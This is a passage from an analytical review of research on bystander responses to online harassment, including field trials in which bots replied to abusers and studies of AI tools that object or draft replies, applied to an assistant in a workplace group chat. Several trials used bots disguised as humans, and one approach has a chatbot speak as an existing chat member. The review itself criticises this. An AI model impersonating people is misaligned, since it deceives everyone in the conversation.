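An objection may also influence whether other witnesses act. Costello, Hawdon and colleagues surveyed 958 Americans aged 18 to 26 for *Defending Others Online* (2023). People who more often saw others defend the targets of online abuse also defended targets more often. Each additional point on the four-point scale of how often they saw this was associated with 2.83 times the odds of intervening more often. Seeing site administrators delete abuse was not significantly associated with intervening.

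A single survey can't establish Costello and colleagues' claim that defending others is contagious. People who often defend targets probably spend time in communities where others do so too, and may be more likely to notice it. The questions about what respondents did and what they saw also had nearly the same wording, which tends to inflate the correlation between their answers.

PsyPost's *Confronting workplace prejudice can reset social norms* describes research on whether challenging a biased remark at work changes what onlookers think is acceptable there. Wood and colleagues report two of the experiments. In one, participants thought people at the workplace disapproved of prejudice more strongly when they saw a White person challenge bias against Mexican job candidates than when they saw nobody challenge it. In the other, about bias against Black people, only Black participants drew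 that conclusion. So if Ruth objects, Anil could realize that the mockery isn't an accepted joke, but other onlookers may not.

Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling Hate Speech Online*, tested whether the type of reply to online abuse affects what onlookers say they would do. They recruited 250 adults in the UK and analysed data from 246. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions of a short Twitter thread in which user A posted something and user B answered with anti-Chinese abuse. In four versions, user C then tried to educate B, called on others to intervene, changed the subject or insulted B. In the fifth, C did not reply. Participants rated how likely they were to take each of eight actions, from 1 to 5.

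| C's reply | Would ignore the tweets | Would report B | Would comfort A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educates B | 4.10 | 3.22 | 2.76 |
| Calls on others to intervene | 3.45 | 3.71 | 2.76 |
| Changes the subject | 4.16 | 3.60 | 2.76 |
| Insults B | 3.94 | 3.30 | 2.34 |
| No reply | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.52 |

Jia and Schumann compared each type of reply with no reply on the actions they expected it to change. Only one of the nine comparisons was significant. People who saw C change the subject were about half a standard deviation more inclined to ignore the abuse. A broader test of all five groups on the same question narrowly missed its corrected threshold (p = 0.008, against a required 0.006).

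That finding is directly relevant to the distract tactic. Jia and Schumann suggest two explanations. The new topic may draw attention away from the abuse, or onlookers may conclude that C didn't think the abuse was serious and so see no need to act. The second would be an online version of the shrugging actors in the smoke-filled room. An assistant that asked about the banner size straight after Colin's imitation might also give Anil the impression that it didn't think the abuse was serious.

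The evidence against distraction is weaker than it sounds, though. The educational reply averaged almost as high, at 4.10 against 4.16, but Jia and Schumann did not test for an effect there because they had not predicted one. Based on the paper's figures, a separate test would have given a p-value of about 0.02. Perhaps people are more willing to scroll past once anyone has dealt with the abuse reasonably, which would be diffusion of responsibility and not a fault specific to distraction.

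People who saw the change of subject were no less willing to comfort the target and only slightly less willing to report the harasser. The experiment measured only a side effect of distraction, not whether the harasser stopped or the target felt better. An unrelated tweet can't interrupt much because the abuse remains just above it, but a question about the printer can move a six-person chat on to another subject.

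The lack of effect from the other replies is not strong evidence either. With about 50 people in each group, Jia and Schumann could reliably detect only medium to large differences. They note that earlier studies with far larger samples of real Twitter and Facebook conversations found that counterspeech encourages more counterspeech. Nearly half of Jia and Schumann's participants were Asian-Chinese, so many were reading abuse of their own group, which bystanders usually aren't.

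### Aggressive defence

Some people defend a target by attacking the harasser. Rong, Chu and Zhao (2023), in *Qualitative analyses on the classification model of bystander behavior in cyberbullying*, recorded how often this happens in real group chats. They joined 230 groups on the Chinese messaging service QQ, with almost 75,000 people online in total. In each group, an experimenter staged an incident lasting up to a minute, using one account to play a bully and another to play the victim, then recorded replies for the next several hours.

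Only 231 people said anything. Rong and colleagues classed 80 of the replies aimed at the bully as moderate, such as asking the bully to watch their words, and 36 as excessive, which covered taunts, hostile questions and abuse. Nearly a third of people's attempts to confront the bully were therefore aggressive, compared with 22% in a questionnaire the researchers had given to 434 students beforehand.

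In 71 questionnaire answers, students also said they would write privately to the bully or the victim. Nobody did so in the real groups, although the experimenters controlled both accounts and would have received the messages. Most of these groups were large and full of strangers, so people who know Marta might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that somebody is helping privately when the chat is silent.

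Rong and colleagues count aggressive defence as harmful because, they argue, it angers the bully, who may then hurt the victim more, and it can start a new round of bullying with the original bully as the victim. Their experiment didn't test this, because an experimenter played the bully and there was no real anger to observe. They also define excessive confrontation partly by whether it makes the bully retaliate, which assumes the conclusion. Crockett (2017) similarly argues that moral outrage in general can lead to punishment that dehumanises people and grows into destructive feuds.

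The experiments that come closest to testing the idea offer little support for it. Jia and Schumann expected that seeing C insult B would make onlookers more willing to post insults or agree with B, but found no significant increase in either. Wood and colleagues found that argumentative confrontations reduced bias by 0.43 standard deviations and purely educational ones by 0.60, but the difference was not significant. However, people like hostile confronters less.

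Results from real conversations are more mixed. Jia and Schumann cite work by Lasser and colleagues in which replies that stated a simple opinion without insults, or used sarcasm, predicted less hate and toxicity in the long run but more in the short run. Replies that stressed the divide between groups were associated with more hate. These are correlations, and heated threads may attract such replies. Choosing how an assistant should respond is easier, because insulting Colin has no demonstrated advantage over a calm request and would embarrass everyone who had let it into the chat.

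### Retaliation against the target afterwards

If Ruth's message humiliates Colin, he may take it out on Marta later, in a private message or by leaving her out of a meeting. None of the studies in this section measured such retaliation, and most could not have. In the confrontation experiments, participants stereotyped people they saw only in photographs. Sawaoka and Monin's observers read about offenders but did not meet them, and the victim in the QQ groups was an experimenter's second account. Jia and Schumann note that social media data leave out private messages to the victim, so researchers who analyse public threads would miss retaliation too.

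The closest evidence on retaliation is Hamby and colleagues' survey, in which some victims said that a bystander had made things worse. Some of them may have suffered retaliation, but they could also have meant that the bystander joined in or that the fight grew. Measuring retaliation directly would be hard to arrange. Researchers would have to ask targets a week or a month later whether the harasser had contacted them privately, and compare cases in which somebody had objected publicly with similar cases in which nobody had.

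This gap matters more for an assistant than for Ruth. A harasser can direct his resentment at a human objector. Colin gains little from being cold to software, but he may suspect that Marta asked it to speak, or blame Ruth for adding it to the chat. An assistant's objection might therefore put someone else at risk instead. This is conjecture, but it's a reason for an assistant to find out what Marta wants before it objects publicly in her name.

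### Where backlash and escalation have been observed

Researchers have mostly tested for changes in opinions and intentions. Claims about more serious dangers, in which somebody suffers further harm, rest on argument or self-reports. The exception is injuries in street fights, which camera footage has shown to be uncommon.

| Condition | Reported or expected result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody objects to a prejudiced remark | The offender likes them less, but usually shows less bias | Tested, mostly in private and with students |
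| The objector belongs to the insulted group | People see a complainer and accept the message less, though later bias falls about as much | Tested for racism |
| The objection concerns subtle sexism | The offender dismisses it or finds it funny | Tested, partly with imagined scenes |
| Many people post angry replies | Observers sympathise more with the offender | Tested with two replies against ten, among strangers |
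| Somebody changes the subject | Onlookers are more inclined to ignore the abuse | Tested once, with a borderline result |
| The offender doesn't accept that they did anything wrong | The rebuke fails or makes them defensive | Conjectured |
| Somebody insults the harasser | Onlookers become abusive too | Tested once and not found |
| Somebody insults the harasser | The harasser retaliates and the conflict grows | Conjectured |
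| Somebody stresses the divide between groups | Hate in the conversation increases | Observed as a correlation only |
| Somebody confronts the harasser | The harasser turns on the person who intervened | Reported by bystanders in surveys, not tested by experiment |
| Somebody confronts the harasser publicly | The harasser punishes the target in private | Conjectured, and not measured in any of these studies |

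## Field experiments with automated replies to abuse

A few researchers have replied to real abuse online and then tracked what the abusers posted over the following days or weeks. These trials avoid two weaknesses of laboratory experiments on confrontation, because the participants had insulted someone of their own accord and most didn't know they were being studied. The replies came from bots (accounts run wholly or partly by software), which passed for people in the main public trials.

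### Reproving users of a slur on Twitter

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, searched Twitter in August and September 2015 for people who had aimed an anti-Black slur at another user. He kept only white men who used offensive words more often than three-quarters of ordinary users, and he dropped anyone who seemed to be talking to a friend. That left 242 people. He abandoned plans for a similar experiment on misogynist abuse because so many people used misogynist terms affectionately that he couldn't pick out the real harassment.

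Within 24 hours of the slur, each man in the treatment groups received a reply from one of Munger's accounts reminding him that there are "real people who are hurt when you harass them". All the accounts used the same cartoon face, with either light or dark skin and a name to match. Some had at most ten followers, and others had just over 500, which Munger had bought. Munger used each of the four combinations of skin color and follower count to reply to about 50 men. A control group received no reply.

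Only the white account with many followers made a statistically significant difference. In the first week, the men it reprimanded cut their use of the slur by 0.26 uses a day more than the control group did. The difference was 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could no longer detect it. He estimates that the 50 men it reprimanded used the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the reply.

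That estimate depends partly on Munger's decision to count men whose accounts disappeared or became private as having stopped using the slur. This assumption favours the most successful group, because 18% of its members dropped out, compared with 4% of those who heard from the Black account with many followers. When he instead assumed that the missing men hadn't changed, the effects were similar but slightly smaller.

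About 30% of the men replied to the reproof, some of them with abuse. Munger also looked separately at the 84 who showed their real name or photograph. Their use of the slur did not fall after a message from any of the accounts. Those who heard from the Black account with few followers used it 0.28 times a day more than the control group. With about 17 men in each group, that result could easily be due to chance, and Munger urges caution about it. Still, these 84 men are the subgroup most like Colin, who posts under his own name to people who know him.

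In a follow-up during the 2016 US election campaign, Munger reprimanded people who were arguing uncivilly about politics. *Don't @ Me* (2021) reports that messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one. An earlier draft, *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter* (2017), describes bots that shared the political identity of the people they reprimanded.

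Munger tried to make his accounts look human by posting remarks about strawberry season and retweeting news articles, and only three of the 242 men accused them of being bots. He expected people who suspected a bot to respond less to the message. If he is right, an openly identified assistant would achieve less with the same words than his accounts did.

### Gentle reminders on Reddit

Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, tested the idea on Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits. For about six months, their bot monitored one subreddit about men's rights and another for questions that people are too afraid to ask elsewhere. When it detected a personal attack, it waited three to six minutes before replying, to seem human. The researchers had bought an established account and given it a male username, and one of them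 posted from it every day on topics such as jazz albums and the habits of octopuses.

Bilewicz and colleagues tested a bot that first sympathised with the attacker, then either expressed disapproval, appealed to general values such as respect, or drew attention to the feelings of the person under attack. They compared 454 users who received a reply with 437 users of other subreddits who did not.

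| Reply | Users | Attacks per 100 comments, 60 days before | Attacks per 100 comments, 60 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Appeal to values | 141 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Empathy for the target | 105 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| No reply | 437 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

All three kinds of reply did better than no reply, and they did not differ significantly. Attacks fell by between a fifth and a third, which would be a useful result for a one-sentence reply from a stranger.

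But Bilewicz and colleagues did not assign users at random. The control users came from other subreddits, where attitudes to abuse may have been changing differently. The bot also replied just after an attack, when a user may have been unusually angry, whereas the researchers picked the control users' starting date at random. Part of the fall in abuse could therefore have happened because users calmed down on their own.

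Another problem is that the study included only users who commented at least as often after the reply as before it. If the reply annoyed some people into posting less, this rule removed them from the treated group but removed no comparable people from the control group. Several of the researchers also worked for Samurai Labs, the company whose software detected the attacks.

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023) describes a live test on Twitter in which a language model replied to hateful tweets about Ukrainian refugees. The researchers report that the replies reduced other users' engagement with the tweets. That is worthwhile on a public site, where hateful posts compete for readers, but less so in Marta's chat, where everyone will read Colin's message anyway. The result also doesn't show whether the people who wrote the tweets changed.

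### Seven ways to answer an insult

Hemphill, Burton and colleagues reported a much larger trial in June 2026, using data from November 2019 to April 2020. Their paper, *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, set out to automate Latané and Darley's five steps. The software read new comments from across Reddit and flagged a comment only if a language model classed it as an insult and it aimed an insulting word at "you". In testing, about one in eight flagged comments was not an insult.

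The software found 26,298 people who had posted insults, and the researchers randomly assigned 2,955 of them to receive a reply. A bot then sent each of them a single reply, chosen at random from 35 prewritten ones. As in the earlier trials, the accounts looked human, and team members also used them to post ordinary comments, which outnumbered the automated replies.

The replies used seven strategies. Six came from older work on managing conflict in organisations, and the team added memes because Reddit users like them. Hemphill and colleagues counted each person's insults over the next week. They conclude in their abstract that automated replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults, with appreciation performing best, but their detailed results are much less encouraging.

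People who received a reply were about as likely to insult somebody again that week as people who didn't (odds ratio 1.013, where 1 means no difference). The control group averaged 1.14 insults that week, and all seven treated groups averaged more, from 1.17 for memes to 1.28 for confrontation. If replies had no effect and each treated group was equally likely to land above or below the control group, all seven would land above it about once in 128 tries. This figure is rough because a few prolific insulters can shift an average, and one person in the control group posted 192 insults. Still, the simplest comparison in the trial shows no sign that replies helped.

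### Where the reduction comes from

The favourable result comes from a model that predicts the number of insults from whether the person received a reply and from their earlier behaviour. In this model, a reply multiplies the predicted number by 1.064, and by a further 0.987 for each percentage point of the person's comments that were insults in the previous month. Hemphill and colleagues call these figures odds ratios, but in a model of counts they multiply the predicted count.

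If *x* is the earlier percentage, the number of insults predicted with a reply, divided by the number predicted without one, is

1.064 × 0.987^*x*

For somebody who had posted no insults in the previous month, the model predicts 6.4% more insults after a reply. The reply starts to reduce the number only where the expression falls below 1:

*x* = ln 1.064 ÷ −ln 0.987 = 0.0620 ÷ 0.0131 ≈ 4.7

A reply lowers the predicted number of insults only for people whose earlier comments were more than about 4.7% insults. Rounding in the published figures could move this threshold to between about 4.5% and 5%, and statistical error could move it further.

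This sum assumes that *x* is measured in percentage points, which Hemphill and colleagues do not state clearly but which is the only sensible reading. If *x* ran from 0 to 1 instead, the expression could never fall below 1.05, and replies would increase insults for everyone. That would contradict their graph and text, in which replies help people with high earlier percentages. It would also mean that somebody who had posted nothing but insults would later post only about 8% more of them than somebody who had posted none.

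The paper doesn't give the share of people above 4.7%. In the Reddit trial by Bilewicz and colleagues, attacks averaged about 2% of comments even among people who had made at least one, so most people there would have been below 4.7%. This is only a rough guide, because the trial used a different detector and studied different users. A high percentage also doesn't always indicate a habitual abuser, since a person who wrote four comments in a month, one of them an insult, has a rate of 25%.

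Another limitation is that the model uses only 9,229 people, while the other analyses use 23,756. These are probably the people who insulted somebody again during the week, since the researchers first modelled whether people did so and then how often. If so, the model no longer compares two complete random groups. The effect on the results is probably small, because replies made no detectable difference to who insulted again, but it's a reason to trust the simple averages more.

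### Whether appreciation did best

Hemphill and colleagues also modelled each strategy separately. The table below applies their figures to two imaginary people, one whose comments were 2% insults in the previous month and one whose comments were 10% insults. Each figure compares the predicted number of insults after a reply with the number after no reply. The last column shows whether insults then made up a higher or lower share of the 10% person's comments.

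| Strategy | Example of a reply | Users | Insults, 2% before | Insults, 10% before | Share of comments, 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise | "I'm sorry this conversation got so dark" | 258 | 1% fewer | No change | Higher |
| Appreciate | "We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language" | 269 | 19% more | 22% fewer | Lower |
| Avoid | "this conversation has taken an unfortunate turn" | 447 | 3% fewer | 6% fewer | Lower |
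| Compromise | "can't we agree to disagree?" | 474 | 11% fewer | 8% fewer | Higher |
| Confront | "Just stop with the insults already" | 509 | 2% more | 22% fewer | Higher |
| Meme | A comic image about staying calm | 479 | 3% more | 21% more | Lower |
| Smooth | "Hey man, do you need a hug?" | 272 | 33% more | 33% more | Lower |
| All replies together | | 2,708 | 4% more | 7% fewer | Slightly higher |

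For appreciation, the multipliers are 1.318 and 0.949, so the same calculation gives 0.276 ÷ 0.0523, or about 5.3%. Below that level, the model predicts that thanking people for their opinions leads to more insults than leaving them alone. People who received appreciation also had 27% higher odds of insulting somebody again, although that result is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

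Hemphill and colleagues recommend appreciation because it is the only strategy that significantly reduced both the number and the share of insults among frequent insulters. But confrontation starts to reduce the number at an insult rate of about 2.7%, and the model predicts fewer insults after confrontation than after appreciation for everyone below about 10%. They advise against compromise, yet it is the only strategy that significantly reduced the number of insults from people who had rarely insulted anyone. Smoothing, in which the bot offered a hug, raises the number of insults by a third but lowers their share, which would make sense only if the recipients went on to comment much more.

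The results are so inconsistent that they look more like noise than seven distinct effects. The analysis has 42 figures for the strategies, so a few would look important by chance. If the 269 people who received appreciation insulted again at the same rate as everyone else, about 105 of them did, and the estimate of how often they repeated insults is based on only those people. Hemphill and colleagues say they weren't aiming to test individual strategies formally. The trial is therefore not a good reason to make an assistant thank people who post abuse.

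The bots could not adapt their replies to the insult, the person or the subreddit, so the study does not show that well-chosen replies fail. Hemphill and colleagues think this limitation led them to underestimate what bots can do. A current model could at least avoid mismatched replies, such as offering a hug to someone who has just used a racial slur.

### The claim that nobody lashed out

Hemphill and colleagues conclude that bystander bots do not cause a backlash of increased vitriol. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that one reply from a stranger doesn't greatly increase insults on average. They found no difference in how many people insulted again, but the number of insults was slightly higher in every treated group, and their model predicts an increase for people who had rarely insulted anyone.

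They also counted insults anywhere on Reddit without recording who received them, so they could not distinguish someone who spent the week insulting the original target from someone who insulted strangers in arguments about films. Their detector missed private messages and insults that didn't contain the word "you".

The paper also cites the karma, or net approval, that other users gave the replies as evidence that the community welcomed the bots. But its analysis compares the strategies with each other, and shows only that the other six were more popular than apologies. The analysis also has 293,192 observations, although the bots posted fewer than 3,000 replies, and the paper does not explain the difference. Memes were the most popular replies, yet frequent insulters posted more insults after receiving one. An assistant that learned from onlookers' reactions could therefore become funnier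 without helping the target any more than before.

The claim also covers only the places where the bots posted. Before the experiment, a team member spent hours each day posting replies by hand and watching how people reacted. After this pilot, the team kept the bots out of subreddits about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights because of the general level of hostility there and because teasing was often acceptable. They also avoided forums that forbade bots. These exclusions were responsible, but they removed the communities where a backlash seemed most likely. The team may have been too cautious about men's rights forums, since Bilewicz and colleagues ran their bot in one and reported success. However, Bilewicz and colleagues counted only people who kept commenting, which makes it hard to be sure.

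For private groups, teasing matters more than the list of topics. A chat among friends or colleagues often has its own patterns of acceptable teasing, which was one reason the team expected a bot to be unwelcome.

### Private conversations with a chatbot

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested an approach closer to what an honest assistant could do. They asked the moderators of 58 subreddits to take part, and seven agreed. Between August 2023 and April 2024, whenever one of these subreddits removed a comment that an automated tool also rated as toxic, a bot sent the commenter a private message. The bot identified itself as a bot designed by university researchers and asked whether the person would like to talk.

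Of the 7,393 people contacted, 893 (12%) agreed to talk. Foote and colleagues randomly assigned them either to a conversation or to a control group that heard nothing more. They paid nobody, so the response rate suggests how many people might accept a real offer of this kind.

| Wave | What the chatbot did | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helped the person see why the comment was inappropriate | 106 |
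| 1 | Did the same by telling stories | 98 |
| 1 | Did the same by appealing to the community's norms and rules | 101 |
| 1 | No conversation | 91 |
| 2 | Asked what makes online conversations productive | 135 |
| 2 | Asked about online behaviour the person wasn't proud of | 113 |
| 2 | No conversation | 249 |

The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and conversations typically lasted three messages on each side. In the first wave, it quoted the removed comment and asked why the person had written it. Many people justified themselves or found the bot condescending, including one who asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

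For the second wave, Foote and colleagues made the bot more casual and told it not to dwell on the comment. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Some of those people described loneliness or a combative upbringing. However, the new invitation didn't mention the removed comment, and 9% accepted it, compared with 20% in the first wave. The conversations may have gone better partly because different people agreed to have them.

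Foote and colleagues found that none of this significantly affected how toxic people's comments were, how often they commented or whether moderators removed another of their comments. They compared the four weeks before the removal with the four weeks after it. In the second wave, they also found no difference in whether Reddit had suspended the account. People who reflected on their behaviour did not improve more than those who didn't.

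The trial can rule out a large improvement but not a modest one. In the second wave, about 60% of the control group had another comment removed in the following month. The estimated effect of a conversation on that rate was close to zero, with a margin of error of around eight percentage points either way.

Foote and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may have said what the researchers wanted to hear, or they may have meant it and then lost their temper again. Those who had good conversations may also have posted little abuse before, which left little room for improvement. People with a more toxic record were more likely to be hostile to the bot, which supports this last explanation.

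Several recent experiments have found that short conversations with AI can change people's opinions, but most participants were paid volunteers who reported their own views. Foote and colleagues' result suggests that an assistant that can win an argument with Colin may not stop him mocking Marta.

### What trials on strangers can't show about a private group

Munger's search would have missed Colin because he used no slur, and Hemphill and colleagues' detector would have missed his imitations of Marta's voice notes because they contain no insulting word aimed at "you". Munger also removed anyone who seemed to be talking to a friend, which was reasonable because he couldn't tell abuse from affection. The researchers made their task manageable by leaving out the relationships and teasing that make harassment in a private chat hard to judge.

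The measure these trials used doesn't suit a small group either. Suppose Colin has posted 60 messages in the past month, two of them imitations of Marta. His rate is 3.3%, and the model for all replies together predicts about 2% more insults if a bot answers him. Nobody in a chat of six people could notice such a difference, and a rise or fall that small is no reason for or against speaking to him. Marta cares whether he imitates her a third time. The trials measured averages across a person's comments to everybody and did not record whether the abuser left the original target alone.

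None of the researchers asked the targets anything. A reply that has no effect on the abuser might still show the target that somebody disapproved, which Right To Be considers one of the main purposes of intervening, though it might also embarrass the target. A trial that measures only abusers' behavior could find that bots fail to reform them without testing the best reason for using bots.

The bots were also unfamiliar to the users and replied only once. An assistant would still be in Marta's chat the next morning, keeping the task list, and so would Colin. He might pay more attention to it because the whole team uses it, or less because he can tell it what to do. Repeated reminders could gradually get him to stop or merely irritate him. No user in Hemphill and colleagues' trial received more than one reply, so their results don't show what repeated reminders would do.

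A person on a public site can also easily go elsewhere. Hemphill and colleagues wonder whether some of the people they reprimanded became less active, although they found no difference in the total number of comments. Colin can't stop posting in a chat he needs for work, but he could move the joke to a second chat without Marta and the assistant. A researcher who watched only the original chat would mistake that for a success.

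## Experiments with an AI or robot as the third party

The bots on Twitter and Reddit mostly passed for people, and the researchers who ran them tracked what abusers did next. Other researchers have studied machines that people know are machines, and looked mainly at how witnesses respond. Their experiments are closer to the situation of an assistant in a group chat, but they are small, and most use staged or simulated incidents.

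### A machine that objects by itself

In *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (2015), Malte Jung, Nikolas Martelaro and Pamela Hinds placed a robot in 57 teams that were solving a problem together. Each team had two participants and a confederate, an actor working for the researchers. The confederate attacked either a teammate's work or the teammate personally. In some teams the robot then tried to repair the damage, and in others it did not.

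After a personal attack, teams were more aware of the conflict if the robot had responded to it. Jung and his colleagues had not expected this. They thought that teams tend to suppress this kind of conflict and that the robot made that harder.

A vendor that asked members how harmonious their chat felt would probably rate the robot poorly for making conflict more noticeable. But Marta already knows about the conflict, while Anil and Ruth can't tell whether anything is wrong. A remark that makes the problem more noticeable would help them recognize it, which is the second of Latané and Darley's steps. The experiment doesn't show that the person under attack felt better, and because the attacker was an actor, it couldn't test whether a real attacker would have stopped.

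Ueda and colleagues (2021) took a different approach, in which a chatbot speaks as an existing member of a group chat to calm bullying. The message could be more persuasive because it appears to come from a person, but the approach deceives everyone else in the chat. If an assistant did this in Ruth's name, Colin would be cold to her and Marta would thank her for words she never wrote. An assistant that members know to be software can't honestly do this. Ruth could get a similar benefit by reading the assistant's draft and sending it herself.

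### Civilbot

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a bot that openly opposes hateful posts. They recruited 58 people through the Chinese messaging app WeChat and analysed data from 52 of them, aged 18 to 27. All were active online and opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it, much like Anil.

Participants used an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and chose eight questions. Under each one they read a few neutral answers followed by a real hateful one, for example about nurses or Koreans. They rated how confident they felt about countering it and how willing they were to join in. Civilbot, which was labeled as belonging to the platform, then posted a reply, and participants gave both ratings again.

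GPT-5 wrote the replies beforehand in eight styles, one for each combination of form (question or statement), tone (friendly or sharp) and appeal (to facts and reasoning or to feelings). Each participant saw all eight styles.

On five-point scales, participants gave Civilbot 3.33 for credibility and 3.31 for overall agreement, but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Many found the replies generic, and some said the formal wording looked ridiculous next to casual abuse. Some were reassured that anything had opposed the post.

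Appeals to facts scored better than appeals to feelings on argument quality and on how far participants accepted the argument, though this advantage disappeared when the replies were sharp rather than friendly. Several participants disliked emotional language from a machine. One said of its declarations of solidarity, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words." This fits the earlier hint from adolescents' ratings of support on Instagram that a polite request may suit an assistant better than sympathy.

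The preference for facts may not apply to Colin, though. The hateful answers made claims about whole groups of people, which evidence can rebut, but Colin typed out an accent without claiming anything. The most relevant fact is that Marta asked him to stop.

Participants also held Civilbot to a different standard from themselves. Some worried about a machine attacking a human, particularly over a mild post, but their own replies to the hateful answers tended to be sharp. One wanted to do the venting and leave the AI in a supporting role. An assistant that rebuked people the way they rebuke each other would therefore probably seem too harsh.

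Participants didn't want Civilbot to reply to every post. They thought extreme posts were better removed than argued with, and that replying to a mild post could be excessive. One said that such a reply "really felt like attacking someone", and another noticed that Civilbot had misinterpreted a post. Mockery among colleagues is closer to the mild posts, where a badly judged reply is most likely to make the harasser look like the victim.

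Some participants believed that a robot's replies would calm a dispute because people don't bother to argue with a robot. The experiment couldn't test this because no hateful poster took part. Some of the real offenders in Foote and colleagues' Reddit trial were hostile to the chatbot.

### A machine that drafts a witness's reply

Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying*, tested EmojiGen, a tool for bystanders who start to write a message but don't send it. A user who sees an abusive comment picks an emoji, such as an angry face or a pair of hands making a heart. A language model then reads the post and the comment and drafts a reply that fits the emoji. The user can post the draft, edit it or discard it.

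The researchers recruited 90 people who said they usually ignored online abuse or only reported it. Participants believed they were trying out a new social network. For about ten minutes they browsed nine posts, each with one bullying comment among ordinary ones, and nobody told them to intervene. Half of them had EmojiGen, and the rest had only the normal comment box.

| Measure | With EmojiGen | Without |
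|---|---|---|
| Supportive comments per person | 4.90 | 2.12 |
| Comments confronting a bully per person | 2.13 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in defending a target (1 to 7) | 4.19 | 3.37 |
| Knowing how to help (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 3.70 |
| Anxiety about intervening (1 to 7) | 4.18 | 4.94 |
| Effort of commenting (1 to 7) | 2.96 | 3.89 |
| Feeling personally responsible (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 4.10 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The increase in confrontation matters most, because people without the tool almost never confronted a bully. If nobody answered the same bully twice, EmojiGen users challenged about one bullying comment in four, and people without the tool about one in 32. In the Boston College experiments, coaching before an incident raised students' confidence but had no detectable effect on what they did. Help during the incident may work better, though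 EmojiGen users met the abuse within minutes of learning about the tool.

The figures for support are less reliable. An average of 4.90 would mean about 220 supportive comments from 45 people, but Qin and colleagues report that this group left only 214 comments of any kind on posts. Their totals give averages of about 4.5 to 4.8 with EmojiGen and 2.5 to 2.7 without, which is still a large difference. They also classed 97% of all comments on posts as support for the victim, though a compliment under a photograph of a new dress may be either a deliberate defence or ordinary politeness.

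Some of the increase may come from the panel's design or novelty. The researchers had chosen emojis that expressed either defiance or comfort, so the panel suggested what to do, which a blank comment box doesn't. They acknowledge that novelty may have played a part, but find some reassurance in their claim that most users edited the drafts. But by their own counts, of the 336 comments that began with EmojiGen, people posted 234 (70%) unchanged, edited 32 and replaced 70 with their own words.

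### Complaints about authenticity

Eighteen participants described shortcomings in EmojiGen. Some said the drafts were too formal or sounded fake, and one called them "insincere and easily ignored by bullies". One thought her own words would have encouraged the target more, because they would show that a person had made an effort. Others were frustrated that the tool wouldn't let them be rude, including User-1, who wanted to swear at racists.

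The last complaint is a point in the tool's favour, since insults have no demonstrated advantage over a calm request. The others are more serious in a small group. Unlike strangers on a public site, Marta knows how Ruth normally writes, so if Ruth sends something that sounds like a customer-service department, Marta may wonder whether she meant it. Qin and colleagues also warn that several people using the same tool could produce a cluster of similar comments, and in a chat of six, two would be enough to look odd.

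The experiment didn't measure how the drafts affected targets or bullies, because both were fictional. Participants also used nicknames and would never meet the bully, so they didn't face the main thing that stops Ruth, which is the next four weeks with Colin. EmojiGen might help Anil, who can't find the words, more than Ruth, who already knew what to write.

### Whether psychological theory improves the draft

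*Designing Psychologically Grounded Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Bystander-Based Cyberaggression Intervention* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from different instructions. The researchers answered each of 1,000 real abusive posts in three ways. One answer was always the same reminder of Reddit's rules against harassment. For another, they simply asked the model GPT-4o to "Generate a bystander intervention response to the comment."

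The last came from AllyGPT, a longer prompt based on bystander research. It told the model to judge how severe the abuse was and whether it targeted a person or a group. The model then chose among calling out the behaviour, correcting false claims, showing the target empathy, advising the target to leave the conversation, and changing the subject.

Three trained psychology students rated the replies from 1 to 5.

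| Reply | Other users would like it | It would improve the discussion | It would change the abuser's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule reminder | 3.50 | 3.81 | 3.06 |
| Plain request to GPT-4o | 4.14 | 4.16 | 3.83 |
| AllyGPT | 3.98 | 3.89 | 3.45 |

Replies from the one-line prompt scored better than AllyGPT's theory-based replies on every measure. In interviews, the raters said AllyGPT's replies tended to assume what the abuser was thinking, which could provoke an argument. They preferred the plain replies' gentler wording and use of "we". AllyGPT also often addressed the target, which one rater thought was too lenient on the abuser.

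These ratings are guesses about effects, since no bystander used the tool and no abuser read a reply. Only one person rated each reply, and the raters may have favored pleasant writing, which wouldn't necessarily stop an abuser. The plain replies averaged 66 words and AllyGPT's averaged 47. Either would be long for Marta's chat, where Ruth's message to Colin was a couple of short sentences.

Raters thought AllyGPT's replies were less likely to change behaviour when the abuse targeted a person than when it targeted a group. This counts against Park and colleagues' suggestion, in their discussion, that AllyGPT's empathy works particularly well when the target is identifiable. The abstract also reports that AllyGPT had the highest ratings for the mildest abuse on two of the three measures, but only 46 of the posts were mild and the pattern comes from exploratory comparisons.

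Some of AllyGPT's advice would be bad for Marta. In one example, it suggested that the person affected step away from the conversation for a while. That may be kind to somebody arguing with strangers, but Marta needs the chat for her work, and she would be leaving because of something Colin did.

### Drafting replies for the target

An AI tool could also help the target of harassment. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) used 80,053 private Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents, some of whom had risk factors for suicide. Such data is rare because researchers can seldom read private conversations.

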